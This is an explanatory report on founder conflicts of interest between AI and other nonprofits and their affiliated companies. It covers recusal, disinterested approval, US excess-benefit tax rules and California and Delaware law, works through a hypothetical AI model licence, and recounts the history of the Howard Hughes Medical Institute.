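# Founder Conflicts of Interest When an AI Nonprofit Controls or Licenses to a Company: Recusal, Disclosure and Disinterested Approval

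## How a founder comes to be on both sides of a decision

Some charities, foundations and trusts control a business, or own something that a business needs, such as a trademark or software. Novo Nordisk, Ikea, Carlsberg and Rolex all have a foundation as controlling owner. Eldar and Orberg (2025), in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, give OpenAI, the clothing company Patagonia and the food company Newman's Own as American examples. A conflict of interest arises when a founder helps to govern the nonprofit and also runs, owns or has invested in the business. The founder then has a say in what the nonprofit demands of the business and a personal stake in the outcome. The usual remedies are for the founder to stay out of the decision, disclose the interest or give up the stake, for people without a stake to approve the decision, or for the two organisations to keep separate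 boards.

In this report, a "mission body" is a nonprofit, foundation or trust with a legal duty to pursue a public purpose. A "commercial affiliate" is a company that the mission body controls, or one that holds a licence from the mission body and has the same founder.

### Steward and operator

A charity holds its assets in trust for the public and may not pay out profits to the people who run it, so it has no shares to sell to investors or grant to engineers. A founder who wants to offer shares must form a company alongside the charity, as OpenAI's founders did. Other founders start with a company. Paul Newman's food business came to belong to a foundation, and the company behind the WordPress publishing software gave the trademark to a foundation and took a licence back. In either case, the founder may have a role in both organisations because they know the technology, donors and investors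 trust them, and in the first years there may be nobody else to do the work.

As a steward of the nonprofit, the founder should get as much as possible for its public purpose. As an operator or owner of the company, the founder wants low costs, free use of the nonprofit's assets and a rising share price. These aims usually agree, since a failing company doesn't help the mission, but they conflict over particular decisions.

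Licence terms are the clearest case, because the company pays every dollar of royalty that the mission body receives. Asset transfers raise the same problem in a single, larger transaction. Jesse Finfrock, a lawyer who teaches social enterprise law at Berkeley, explained in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Example Is Lesson for Nonprofit Tandem Entity Formation* (2024) that a US public charity must receive at least fair market value for what it transfers to a related company, and that intellectual property is notoriously hard to value. A founder who prefers a low figure can usually find an argument for one. Finfrock also considers misalignment certain where the nonprofit's staff earn less than the company's, particularly if the company grants equity. Issuing new shares can reduce the mission body's stake or increase the founder's.

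The remaining two decisions, when to release a product and whom to appoint as directors, have no price. A mission body that exists to keep a technology safe may want to delay a product that the company needs to sell, and no valuer can tell the board how long a delay is justified. Whoever appoints the directors also decides who will judge the founder's next conflict.

The harm a conflicted founder can do depends on why the nonprofit controls the company. Eldar and Ørberg distinguish companies that a nonprofit controls for income, such as Novo Nordisk, from those it controls to hold them to a social purpose, such as OpenAI. A conflicted founder can cost the nonprofit money in the first case, and in the second can also defeat the purpose of the control, for instance by releasing a product too early. Eldar and Ørberg think legal reform should focus less on independence from founders and donors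 and more on independence from investors with an economic interest in the company. That is a fair point about a founder who draws a modest salary and owns no shares, but a founder with a large block of shares is one of those investors.

### Loyalty, recusal and disinterest

The underlying legal principle is the duty of loyalty. According to a text on charity governance in Tax Notes, a US tax publication, directors must put the charity's interest ahead of their own and ahead of that of "some other person or organization". The reference to organizations matters because an overlapping director, who sits on the boards of both the mission body and the affiliate, owes loyalty to each and may be in difficulty over a contract between them even without owning shares.

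A related-party transaction is a deal between an organisation and either an insider or a company in which an insider has an interest. The New York State Senate's *Definitions*, a section of the state's nonprofit statute, defines related parties as directors, officers and other people with similar influence, their relatives, and any entity in which one of them holds 35% or more. A company in which the founder holds 30% is therefore not itself a related party. Its licence from the founder's foundation is still a related-party transaction, because the founder, as a director, is a related party with a financial interest in the licence.

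Recusal is broader than abstention, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A director who abstains only declines to vote. A speaker in AHLA's *Health Care Corporate Governance Issues Related to Abstention and Recusal*, a podcast for health lawyers, describes recusal as removing oneself from the entire process around a decision. Full recusal means staying out of the preparation, the discussion and the vote.

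A Canadian founder's case depended on this difference. Annette Verschuren chaired Sustainable Development Technology Canada, a foundation that the federal government had set up in 2001 to fund clean technology. She had also founded an energy storage company, NRStor, and remained its chair, chief executive and majority shareholder. She sat on the boards of two nonprofit accelerators, one of which she had founded, that nominated young companies for the foundation's funding. According to the Conflict of Interest and Ethics Commissioner's *Verschuren Report*, the foundation had a thorough recusal policy. Weeks before a meeting, staff sent directors a table of applicants with a short description of each project. Directors had to declare their conflicts before they could open the detailed files, and they could not see the files for projects where they had declared one. At the meeting, a director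 with a conflict had to leave the boardroom or the call.

When companies linked to the two accelerators came up, Verschuren declared the conflict and in most cases abstained, but she stayed in the room. In March 2020 and March 2021 she also took part in decisions to send emergency pandemic payments to all companies with existing grants, including NRStor, after being wrongly advised that she need not step out. Konrad von Finckenstein, the Conflict of Interest and Ethics Commissioner, found in July 2024 that she had broken the Conflict of Interest Act on both counts. He found no evidence that she had tried to sway her colleagues, and the payments had not been her idea, but this did not excuse her. *Former SDTC Chairperson failed to comply with Conflict of Interest Act* (2024) explains that the purpose of leaving is to ensure that a person's "mere presence cannot influence the decision of others".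 He also criticized the board for not always considering applications one by one. When a board approves forty grants in a single motion, a director with an interest in one of them cannot step out for that grant alone.

The Canadian statute covers public office holders, but rules for private charities elsewhere draw much the same line. The IRS, the US tax agency, offers applicants for charitable status a sample policy under which an interested person may make a presentation to the board but must then leave during the discussion and the vote. Charities may adopt a different policy, but in New York recusal is required by law. The New York State Senate's *Related party transactions* (2017), another section of the nonprofit statute, bars a related party from deliberations and voting but allows the board to ask for background or answers beforehand. This is practical because the founder often knows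 more about the deal than anyone else, but it also means the founder can frame the choice for the remaining board members before leaving the room.

Someone has to remain to make the decision, and the terms "independent" and "disinterested" describe who is fit to do so. An independent director generally has no job or other disqualifying tie to the organisation, whatever the decision. New York's definition, which mostly concerns past ties, excludes anyone who has worked for the nonprofit or its affiliates in the past three years, or who received more than $10,000 in direct compensation from them in any of the last three fiscal years. It also excludes people with a job at, or a substantial stake in, a firm that did more than a set amount of business with the nonprofit over the same period. A disinterested director, by contrast, has no stake in the decision at hand. The Delaware Code's *General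 Corporation Law* requires that the director is not a party to the deal, has no material interest in it, and has no material relationship with someone who does. An interest or relationship is material if it would reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity.

Suppose a retired professor sits on a foundation's board. She has never worked for the foundation or taken money from it. Two years ago she put a large part of her savings into a start-up that had no dealings with the foundation, so she is independent by the New York test. Now the start-up asks the foundation for its first licence. She is still independent, because no money has yet passed between the two, but her investment plainly makes her interested in this deal. If the next item on the agenda is the office lease, she is disinterested again. A scientist on the foundation's payroll, by contrast, is not independent but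 may have no stake in the start-up's licence.

If a listed company's board finds that a director meets the stock exchange's independence criteria, Delaware law presumes that the director is disinterested in a deal to which he or she is not a party. Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) notes that only "substantial and particularized facts", such as a material interest in that deal, can overturn the presumption. The professor's ownership of shares would be such a fact.

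### A licence worth $8 million a year

An invented example makes the remedies easier to compare. A foundation has trained an AI model with donated money and owns it. The foundation's founder is one of its five directors and also runs a company that sells access to the model. The company has $100 million in yearly revenue. The founder owns 30% of it, and outside investors own the rest. Two of the other four directors work for the company. The board must set the terms on which the foundation licenses the model to the company.

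At a royalty of 8% of revenue, the foundation would receive $8 million a year. With a free licence, it would receive nothing, and the $8 million would stay in the company as profit. Before tax, the founder's 30% share of that profit would be $2.4 million a year, and the other shareholders' share would be $5.6 million. The founder would therefore benefit from a free licence, even though the foundation would give up $3.33 for every dollar the founder gained.

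The founder still has a financial interest in a compromise. Each percentage point of royalty is worth $1 million a year to the foundation and costs the founder $300,000, so a founder who argues the board down from 8% to 4% gains $1.2 million a year. The sums are larger for a founder who plans to sell. If buyers value the company at ten times its yearly profit, a free licence instead of an 8% royalty adds $80 million to its price, of which $24 million belongs to the founder.

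The founder may honestly believe in the free licence, and there is a respectable case for it. The company could cut its prices, more people would use the model, and wide use may be the foundation's purpose. But the founder would have the same reason to make this argument if it were wrong, and the other directors learn about the company's finances largely from the founder and the two employees.

The two employees may own no shares, but the founder is their boss. The IRS sample policy treats them as interested persons too, because it counts pay from the other party to a deal as a financial interest. If everyone votes, the founder and the employees can pass the free licence by three to two. If only the founder withdraws, the employees can still tie the vote two to two. The two outsiders decide only if all three withdraw, and whether two directors out of five can validly act for the foundation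 depends on the legal tests that apply to it. NCFP's *Recusals*, advice for family foundations, considers a board where five of six directors have a conflict over a grant. It accepts that the five could withdraw and leave the decision to the sixth, and warns against a conflict policy so strict that the foundation can no longer make grants. That case is easier than this licence, however, because the grant goes to another charity and none of the five would personally receive the money.

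### Owning, licensing and appointing

The example assumes that the foundation has only a contract with the company. Suppose it also held the 70% of shares that belongs to outside investors. A free licence would still cost it $8 million in royalties, but $5.6 million would come back as its share of the added profit. Its net loss would be $2.4 million, which is the founder's gain. If it owned the whole company, the royalty rate would hardly matter to it before tax, and the founder's interest would lie in salary, bonuses and control.

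In some cases, the nonprofit owns the company. Howard Hughes's medical institute owned his aircraft company, and Newman's Own is also structured this way. The Mozilla Foundation owns the company that makes the Firefox browser and also licenses the brand to it. OpenAI had a similar structure from 2019 to 2023, except that outside investors had a claim on part of the profits. According to Finfrock, the nonprofit controlled the for-profit through a wholly owned entity that managed it, and the for-profit had no board of its own. One board was therefore responsible for both sides of any deal between the nonprofit and the for-profit.

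A mission body that only licenses has no vote in the company and no share of its profits. Its power comes from the contract, which can set the price and the conditions of use and give it the right to end the licence. Eldar and Ørberg would not call this control, because they use that word for decisive influence over the company's operations through a majority of votes, the power to appoint the board or similar means. WordPress is the main case of a licence-only arrangement. The foundation's position is weak in the example, where a free licence with no right to end it would leave the foundation with almost nothing to bargain with later.

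In the third structure, the mission body appoints the company's directors but need not own a share of the profits or license anything. At Anthropic, for example, trustees who hold no shares in the company choose members of its board. A founder has no royalty to negotiate down, so the conflict is instead over who gets appointed and what the directors do when a safety decision threatens revenue. Since OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, its mission body has had both the power to appoint directors and a shareholding. The founders of the Center for AI Safety and FutureHouse, two AI research nonprofits, also started companies, and in those cases the founder is the first link to examine, before any shares or contract. Sam Altman's outside investments are a further variation, because the other party to the deal is a company he has invested in but the mission body does not own it, license to it or appoint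 its directors.

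## What the law requires before a nonprofit deals with its founder's company

A US charity that wants to license an AI model to its founder's company must comply with federal tax law and the nonprofit law of the state where it is incorporated. None of these laws forbids the deal outright. Federal law taxes insiders who receive more from the charity than they give it. In California, a court can order the founder to compensate the charity unless the attorney general, a court or a properly informed board has approved the terms. Delaware protects directors from liability if they followed a set procedure or the deal was fair. OpenAI's nonprofit answers to the attorneys general of both states because it is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California.

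Suppose the foundation in the licence example is a public charity, which broadly means that its money comes from many donors or from the public. A private foundation, which usually gets its money from one person or family, is banned from nearly all deals with insiders and may own only a limited share of a company.

### A federal tax on what the founder gains

Section 4958 of the tax code applies when a charity gives an insider more than it gets back. The difference is an "excess benefit", and the insider is a "disqualified person". The IRS's *Excise Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions* (2002), the regulations implementing the section, defines a disqualified person as anyone who could exercise substantial influence over the charity at any time in the five years before the deal. Voting directors always count, so a founder who resigned from the board three years before the deal is still a disqualified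 person. Close relatives of a disqualified person also count, as does any company in which disqualified persons together hold more than 35% of the voting power.

The U.S. Code's *Taxes on excess benefit transactions* sets the insider's tax at 25% of the excess benefit. The insider must also correct the deal, which in practice means repaying the excess with interest. According to the IRS's *Intermediate sanctions*, anyone who fails to do so in time owes a further 200% of the excess, and if several insiders benefited from the same deal, each is liable for the whole tax. Directors who knowingly approved the deal can owe a separate tax of 10% of the excess, up to $20,000 per deal. The IRS may also propose to revoke the charity's tax exemption "in appropriate cases", according to its *Excise tax on excess benefit transactions*.

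In the licence example, suppose the fair royalty is 8% and the foundation grants the licence for free. If the founder owned 40% of the company instead of 30%, the company itself would be a disqualified person, and the excess benefit would be $8 million for each year of the licence. The first tax on one year's benefit would be $2 million. If the company did not repay the foundation in time, the second tax would be $16 million.

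If the founder owns 30%, the company falls outside the definition unless other insiders' shares push the total past 35%. The two employees sit on the foundation's board, so their shares count. If each held 3%, the total would be 36%. If they hold none, the IRS would have to show that the free licence benefited the founder indirectly, and the founder's share of the extra profit, $2.4 million a year, would be a more natural measure of that benefit than the full $8 million. Even that is uncertain, because the rules on indirect benefits fit a payment to the founder better than a rise in the value of the founder's shares. A founder who stays under the threshold is therefore much less exposed to this tax, although the foundation loses just as much.

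A charity can reduce the risk in advance by taking three steps, after which the IRS must presume that the price was fair unless it can produce good evidence to the contrary. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumption that a transaction is not an excess benefit transaction* (2003) applies this presumption to pay, to sales of property and to "the right to use property", which would include a licence. The steps are as follows:

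1. A board or committee made up entirely of people without a conflict approves the terms in advance.
2. Before deciding, it obtains and relies on data about comparable deals. For property, this can be an independent appraisal or offers from an open bidding process.
3. It records the basis for its decision by its next meeting or within 60 days, whichever is later. The record gives the terms, the data, who was present for the debate, who voted and what any member with a conflict did.

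People have a conflict if they or their relatives gain from the deal, or if they work under the direction of someone who does. The founder and the two employees therefore cannot take part in the decision. The founder may answer the committee's questions but may not stay for the debate or the vote.

The two outsiders could form a committee, if state law lets them, and commission an appraisal. They could also invite offers from other AI companies. Suppose the appraiser puts the market rate at 6% to 9% of revenue. If the outsiders agree on 8% and record their reasons, the presumption applies. If they skip a step, the deal is still lawful, but the founder may have to defend the price without the presumption. A free licence would be hard to defend even if they followed every step, because serving the mission through wide use doesn't change what an unrelated company would have paid. The foundation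 could more easily defend a free licence offered to everyone, since the founder's company would then get nothing its competitors couldn't have.

The public can learn something about such deals from Form 990, the annual return that larger charities file with the IRS and must show to anyone who asks. The form asks how many voting directors are independent, whether the charity has a written conflict-of-interest policy, whether directors and officers must disclose their interests every year, and whether the charity monitors compliance. Federal tax law doesn't require a charity to have such a policy.

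A charity uses Schedule L, an attachment to Form 990, to report excess benefits, loans and grants to insiders, and business deals with them above certain amounts. For a business deal, the charity gives the other party's name and relationship to the charity, the amount and a short description. It doesn't have to say how it set the price or who voted. Recent versions of the form also apply a 35% threshold to companies that insiders own, so the licence to the founder's company may not appear there.

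### California: a majority of everyone in office

Section 5233 of the California Corporations Code concerns any deal between a charity and another party in which one of the charity's directors has a material financial interest. The deal counts as self-dealing unless it qualifies for an exception. One exception, as the Nonprofit Law Blog's *California Nonprofit Law* explains, is approval by the attorney general or a court, which can come before or after the deal closes. Another is approval by the charity's own board, for which all of the following must be true:

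- The charity entered into the deal for its own benefit.
- The terms were fair and reasonable to the charity at the time.
- Before the deal took effect, a majority of the directors then in office approved it in good faith, without counting the votes of interested directors. They knew the material facts about the deal and about their colleague's interest.
- The board investigated and concluded in good faith that the charity couldn't have got a better arrangement with reasonable effort, or this was in fact the case.

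The vote count is a serious obstacle for a small board. A board of five needs three votes to approve the licence, even if some directors are barred from voting. It is debatable whether the two employees have a "material financial interest" in the licence, since they own no shares but their pay depends on a company that would gain $8 million a year. If they have no such interest, four directors may vote, and the two outsiders need the support of at least one person who works for the founder. If they do have one, only two directors may vote and the board can't approve the licence.

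The board also can't leave the decision to a committee of the two outsiders, though the federal rules would allow it. California accepts a committee's approval only if it wasn't reasonably practicable to get the board's approval first, and the full board must then ratify the deal at its next meeting by the same majority. The foundation would have to go to the attorney general or a court, or change its board.

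California law also requires more of the directors than the federal test does, because they must look for a better deal. An appraisal shows what similar licences cost elsewhere, but not whether this foundation could have obtained better terms. If a few phone calls would have revealed another reliable company willing to pay 10% on otherwise similar terms, a royalty of 8% fails the California test even though it lies within the appraiser's range.

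If no exception applies, the court has wide discretion over the remedy. It can order the interested director to hand over any profit or to pay the charity for the use of its property, and it considers whether the director acted in good faith. In the example, the use of the model is worth $8 million a year, so the founder could in principle owe more than three times the $2.4 million gained from the free licence.

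A charity can limit how long this risk lasts by reporting the deal. Under the California Code, a suit must begin within two years after the charity gives the attorney general written notice of the material facts. The California Attorney General counts the two years from the date the notice is filed. Without a notice, most plaintiffs have three years from the deal to sue, and the attorney general has ten. This rule is unusual among those covered here because it gives founders a selfish reason to disclose.

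*California § 5227* (2026), part of the state's Corporations Code, also limits who may sit on a charity's board. No more than 49% of the directors may be "interested persons", meaning people the charity has paid for services in the past 12 months, and their relatives. Ordinary directors' fees don't count. On a board of five, two directors may be interested persons. But the company, not the charity, pays the founder and the two employees in the example, so none of them counts towards the limit, and all five directors could work for the company without breaking this rule.

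A director who sits on both boards but owns no shares in the company and earns nothing from it faces a milder test. Under California's *Corporations Code section 5234*, the deal is valid if the board or a committee approves it in good faith, after full disclosure, with enough votes not counting that director's. Without such a vote, the deal is still valid if it was "just and reasonable" to the charity. *Corporations Code section 5235* applies the same "just and reasonable" test to the founder's salary from the charity, and the salary isn't invalid merely because the founder took part in setting it.

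### Delaware: two directors can be enough

Delaware wrote section 144 of its corporation law for business companies, but section 114 of the Delaware Code applies it to nonprofits too, with any members taking the place of stockholders. A business company can protect a deal with a director by putting it to a vote of its disinterested stockholders, but section 114 removes this option for nonprofits. A nonprofit must therefore rely on approval by disinterested directors or, failing that, proof that the deal was fair.

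For the directors' approval to count, all members of the board or committee must know the material facts, including any part the founder played in negotiating the deal. A majority of the disinterested directors must then approve it in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board has a conflict, the Delaware Code requires a committee of at least two directors, each of whom the board has determined to be disinterested. The test for disinterestedness covers employment ties, so the two employees in the example would almost certainly not qualify. The two outsiders would be just enough for a committee. If one of them had a large investment in the company, there could be no committee, and the foundation would have to recruit another director or be ready to prove that the licence was fair.

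The table compares four possible boards, on the assumption that the founder and any employees are interested in both states.

| Foundation's board | California: votes needed | Delaware: votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Founder, two employees, two outsiders | 3, but only 2 can vote | 2 of 2, as a committee |
| Founder, one employee, three outsiders | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Founder, two outsiders | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
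| Founder, two employees, four outsiders | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The original board can approve the licence in Delaware but not in California. It could meet California's requirement by replacing one employee with an outsider or by having both employees resign. Adding outsiders is less efficient because enlarging the board can also raise the number of votes needed for a majority. With one extra outsider, the California board would need four votes and have three.

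Delaware's Section 144 protects the deal even if the founder helped negotiate it, attended the meeting and voted, as long as the disinterested directors gave informed approval. But a foundation that relied on this would lose the federal presumption of fairness, because the tax rules require the founder to leave before the debate. Delaware also doesn't treat outsiders as conflicted merely because the founder nominated them. In the example, a board with a conflicted majority declares the two outsiders disinterested.

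Delaware rewrote section 144 in March 2025, mainly to make it easier for companies to defend deals with a controlling stockholder. Previously, such a deal received lenient review only if both an independent committee and a majority of the other stockholders had approved it. Either approval is now enough, except when the controlling stockholder takes the company private. According to *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the changes also cover past deals, unless a case about them was already pending on 17 February 2025.

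A stockholder of the energy company Clearway challenged the amendment after Clearway bought a wind project asset from its majority owner for $117 million. A committee had approved the purchase, but the board that declared the committee's members independent was mostly made up of directors with a conflict. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendment in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026). It reasoned that the state's Court of Chancery could still hear claims of disloyalty, and that the legislature was entitled to change the standard by which that court judges them. The Supreme Court did not decide whether Clearway had paid too much.

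The new rules on controlling stockholders may also affect some nonprofit founders, because they cover anyone with the right to choose a majority of the board, and a founder who is a nonprofit's only member can have that right. The committee would then also need the power to negotiate the licence and to reject it. The Delaware Supreme Court has said that the committee's approval can stand even if a judge later finds that a member the board considered disinterested was not, as long as a majority of the truly disinterested members supported the deal. On a committee of two, the approval could therefore rest on one valid vote.

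### What a court examines when every director has a conflict

The Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) shows how the proof of fairness works for a charity. The Kirby family's foundation held a large block of shares in Alleghany, in which the family was also heavily invested. Tax rules for private foundations required the foundation to sell, and Alleghany bought the shares. All four foundation directors owned large amounts of Alleghany stock, and two of them sat on its board. Those two stayed away from the Alleghany meetings that approved the purchase, but the court called this "legally irrelevant" because they then voted for the sale as directors of the foundation. Recusal at the company does not protect the charity if the same people approve the deal as the charity's directors.

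No disinterested director was left to approve the sale, so the four directors had to prove that both the negotiations and the price were fair. The foundation's lawyer had bargained for more than a month with Alleghany's bankers, who first insisted on a discount and finally agreed to the market price. Selling to the public would have meant high registration costs and a falling share price, and a private buyer would have wanted a discount because of limits on resale. The attorney general argued that the foundation should have received part of the $26 million that Alleghany saved in tax. The court disagreed, holding that any price above the foundation's next best alternative was fair. It also didn't require an investment bank's opinion.

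By that reasoning, a 5% royalty could be fair if no other company would pay more than 4%, even if the model were worth 8% of revenue to the founder's company. But the Kirby foundation was forced to sell. A foundation that owns a useful AI model can wait, license it to several companies or release it to the public, and these may serve its mission better than a low royalty. A court would also want to see real bargaining, and whoever bargained for the foundation could not take instructions from the founder.

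The court added in a footnote that it would examine a committee's approval more closely for a charity than for a business. Approval by disinterested directors would not be binding if the attorney general proved that the deal clearly threatened the charity's purpose or assets. It is unclear how much of this is still law, because the footnote is older than section 114 and the Clearway case did not involve a charity. The amended section 144 still allows challenges to deals that a company approved in breach of its own charter, and a charity's purpose is normally part of its charter. A licence that defeated the foundation's purpose could therefore probably still be challenged even after the two outsiders had approved it, though one that was merely underpriced would be harder to challenge.

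### Who can take the founder to court

Clearway's deal came before a judge because a stockholder sued. A charity has no stockholders, and the people it exists to help are usually too many and too hard to identify to sue. Nor can they use the federal tax to challenge a deal, because only the IRS can impose it.

California gives the right to sue over self-dealing to the attorney general, the charity itself, its directors and officers, members acting in the charity's name, and anyone the attorney general permits to sue. The list does not include donors or users of the charity's services. In *Musk v. Altman*, OpenAI disputed Elon Musk's right to sue as a donor. Any private plaintiff under section 5233 must also bring the attorney general into the case.

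In California, a nonprofit director who sues fellow directors must hold office when the suit begins, but can continue it after losing the seat. Debra Turner, a director of the Conrad Prebys Foundation in San Diego and the long-time partner of its late founder, sued her four fellow directors in 2017 over a $15 million settlement with the founder's son. Her claims included self-dealing. Six months later the four nominated one another for re-election, nobody nominated her, and she lost her seat. Two lower courts ruled that she could no longer pursue the case. The California Supreme Court reversed those rulings in *Turner v. Victoria* (Guerrero, 2023), reasoning that directors accused of wrongdoing could otherwise end a lawsuit by removing the person who brought it.

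This ruling helps only if a director sues. In the licence example, the founder and the employees have no reason to, and the two outsiders would be challenging a deal they may have approved. If no director sues, the case depends on the attorney general. California had more than 110,000 registered charities with over $850 billion in assets when the court decided Turner's case, and the attorney general told the court that he could not police them alone. As Guerrero noted, an outside official may not learn of the wrongdoing, while a director is well placed to see it.

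Delaware's attorney general made a similar complaint in the Kirby case, objecting that the public would have to rely on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The Delaware Supreme Court answered that state law makes the attorney general responsible for protecting a charity's beneficiaries. It also held that an attorney general who doesn't challenge a conflicted deal in effect ratifies it on their behalf. But the office may not have challenged the deal because it never heard of it. Attorneys general have more influence when a charity needs their consent or wants to avoid a lawsuit, as OpenAI did when it accepted conditions from Delaware and California for its 2025 restructuring.

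## Howard Hughes and Newman's Own: from a sole trustee to required separation

Howard Hughes was the only trustee of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a medical charity, from 1953 until he died in 1976. The institute owned all of the defence contractor Hughes Aircraft and owed money to another company that belonged to Hughes himself. While he lived, the institute had no disinterested trustee who could approve a deal with his company. Delaware's attorney general did not go to court over the institute until 1978. In 1969 Congress responded to worries about such foundations by taxing nearly all their deals with insiders and limiting how much of a business they may own. Since 2018 a foundation has been able to own a whole company if, among other conditions, its large donors and their relatives don't work there.

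### One trustee and an $18 million debt

Hughes had long planned to pay for medical research. *Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, Wernick's history of the organisation, mentions a 1925 will that called for a research institute, and by 1951 Hughes was paying six researchers himself. But Brinkley's *The Richest Foundation* (1986) traces the charity's creation to a crisis at Hughes Tool, the company through which Hughes then ran his aircraft business. He wouldn't let his executives make important decisions but didn't make them himself, and senior staff threatened to resign together. The Secretary of the Air Force threatened to cancel the company's contracts and gave Hughes 90 days to fix the problem. On the 90th day, 17 December 1953, Hughes set up the institute and Hughes Aircraft, and gave the institute all of the new company's stock.

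The institute started with an $18 million debt and no endowment apart from the company. Hughes Tool had also transferred industrial properties to the institute, which leased them to Hughes Aircraft, according to *An Imposition on the Kindhearted American People*, an article from CAFE, a podcast and newsletter publisher. Through these leases and the debt repayment, most of what the institute received from Hughes Aircraft in its first ten years was due to go back to Hughes Tool, and in effect to Hughes. The institute spent less than $45,000 on research in its first full year and less than $5 million by the end of 1963. Wernick puts the total by the time Hughes died at about $63 million, or less than $3 million a year.

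In 1955 the IRS refused to exempt the institute from tax, calling it "merely a device for siphoning off otherwise taxable income". It reversed that decision in 1957, less than three months after Hughes lent $205,000 without interest to a brother of then Vice President Richard Nixon. Brinkley found no apparent reason for the reversal, though some commentators suspected the loan was behind it.

Few records exist of how Hughes handled his two roles. *Oberly v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (Brown, 1984), the Delaware court decision on who controlled the institute, found only one trivial entry in the institute's minute book between 1953 and 1968. The institute had an executive committee, but Hughes chose its members and could dismiss them or abolish it, so it could do little to protect the institute from him. Still, he failed when he tried to make the institute cover Hughes Tool's losses in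 the late 1960s.

### The fight over his successor

Under the charter, only Hughes could choose the next trustee or decide how to choose one. His advisers urged him for years to do one or the other. In 1968 Raymond Cook, a lawyer on the executive committee, drafted bylaws that let the committee name new trustees if Hughes did not. The committee adopted them without telling Hughes, who was furious when he found out. In 1970 he had the bylaws revoked and forced Cook out.

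A year later another of his lawyers, Chester Davis, drafted a 20-word sentence with a similar effect, which ended up in the new bylaws. Davis later sat on the committee, and he gained power from the sentence after Hughes died without naming a successor. The committee relied on it to abolish the position of trustee, which left the committee in charge of the institute and, through it, of Hughes Aircraft.

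Brown ruled in January 1984 that Hughes had probably never approved the sentence. Nobody could remember being told that he had, and Hughes had reacted angrily to Cook's version. The committee's change to the charter was therefore void, and the court would have to appoint trustees. An earlier ruling had removed the administrator of Hughes's estate as a plaintiff because only the attorney general could sue to enforce a charitable trust.

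The attorney general and the institute each chose four of the eight new trustees, who then elected a ninth, Frank Petito, the retired chairman of the investment bank Morgan Stanley. The eight included William Gay, a former Hughes aide, and William Lummis, a relative of Hughes, who had fought each other over the Hughes estate. The Los Angeles Times' *'For Sale' Sign Makes Hughes Aircraft Jittery* (1985) reported that Petito and Irving Shapiro, the trustee who had sponsored him, then played a key role in choosing Morgan Stanley to advise on the sale of Hughes Aircraft. If Petito still had a financial interest in Morgan Stanley, he was not disinterested in that choice, though other trustees could now question it, as no one could when Hughes was the sole trustee.

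The trustees decided to sell Hughes Aircraft because they believed they had a legal duty to diversify the institute's investments, and because the IRS argued that the institute did too little research to deserve its tax status. The company's managers wanted to stay independent and had promoted a partial employee buyout. Shapiro replied, in an interview quoted by the Los Angeles Times, that the institute could not sell the company cheaply "just to be nice guys". In June 1985 General Motors outbid Ford and Boeing with an offer of about $5.2 billion, $2.7 billion of it in cash and the rest in stock. According to the Los Angeles Times' *GM to Purchase Hughes Aircraft* (1985), this was nearly 20 times the company's yearly profit of $266 million, while many competitors were worth 10 to 15 times theirs. At 15 times profit, the institute would have received about $4 billion. A trustee who also ran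 Hughes Aircraft would have had a reason to prefer a lower offer that kept the company independent.

Research spending grew from $56 million in 1983 to about $200 million a year by 1987. Spending had already tripled between 1981 and 1983, when the institute's officers hoped the increase would impress the judge, so the new trustees don't deserve all the credit. The institute settled with the IRS in 1987 by paying $35 million and promising to spend an extra $500 million over ten years.

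The same year, the board forced out Donald Fredrickson, the institute's president and a trustee. Cowen reported in *HHMI* that a law firm had spent six months reviewing his wife's role at the institute, which trustees and officials considered improper and blamed for budget overruns and irregular purchasing. When Hughes was the sole trustee, nobody at the institute could have ordered such a review of him.

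### Why Congress chose a ban

Wright Patman, a Texas congressman, made the Hughes institute a main target of his campaign against tax-exempt foundations. He published his first report on them in 1962 and later proposed closing every foundation after 25 years. The Treasury Department (1965) rejected a limit on their lifespan and concluded that most private foundations did their work without abusing the tax rules. Byrnes (2004), in *Private Foundation's Topsy Turvy Road*, counts the Treasury's study among those in which foundations "sought refuge" from their critics. Yet the Treasury wanted to forbid nearly all deals between a foundation and its donors, directors and officers, even at a fair price.

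Its reasoning came from 15 years' experience with a milder law. In 1950 the House of Representatives had voted for a ban, but Congress enacted the Senate's version, which allowed deals on terms that strangers might have agreed. Under that law a donor could borrow from the foundation if the interest was "reasonable" and the security "adequate". The Treasury noted that the same person might control both sides of a supposedly arm's-length deal. It found that donors resolved close questions in their own favour and that the IRS often couldn't prove them wrong.

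One foundation bought 20,000 shares from its donor at $20 each while they were trading at $18 on the New York Stock Exchange. The total was $40,000 above the market price, but four brokers said $20 was not excessive for so large a block, and the IRS could not prove a violation. Another foundation made 29 loans to its donor over five years. The donor repaid each loan before the foundation closed its books, then borrowed some of the money again a few days later, so the loans never appeared on the balance sheet.

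A third case resembles a licence-back, in which a founder gives property to a mission body that then licenses it to the founder's company. A donor gave buildings to a foundation, and in 1961 he rented them back for about $12,000 and sublet them for about $20,000. He said the difference was payment for managing them. To test that claim, a tax inspector would have had to work out what the management was worth, and the Treasury put the cost of one experienced inspector's year at more than $320,000, including the tax the inspector could have collected elsewhere.

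The Treasury accepted that a ban would block a few deals that were good for charity, but thought these were too rare to justify the effort of policing the rest. This argument is stronger when a family foundation holds shares and buildings than when a foundation owns an AI model that it may be unable to use without the founder's company.

Congress added section 4941, the tax on self-dealing, in December 1969. It largely follows the Treasury's proposal, so a fair price is generally no defence. Section 4943, passed at the same time, deals with ownership of businesses. The Treasury had found that 109 of about 1,300 foundations it surveyed owned at least 20% of some company, and 40 owned all of one. It worried that these companies had an unfair advantage over competitors, that they kept profits that should have gone to charity, and that no rule on self-dealing could cover every favour inside a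 business. For example, one foundation's factory had 800 employees, and the IRS could hardly check whether any of them owed their job to the donor.

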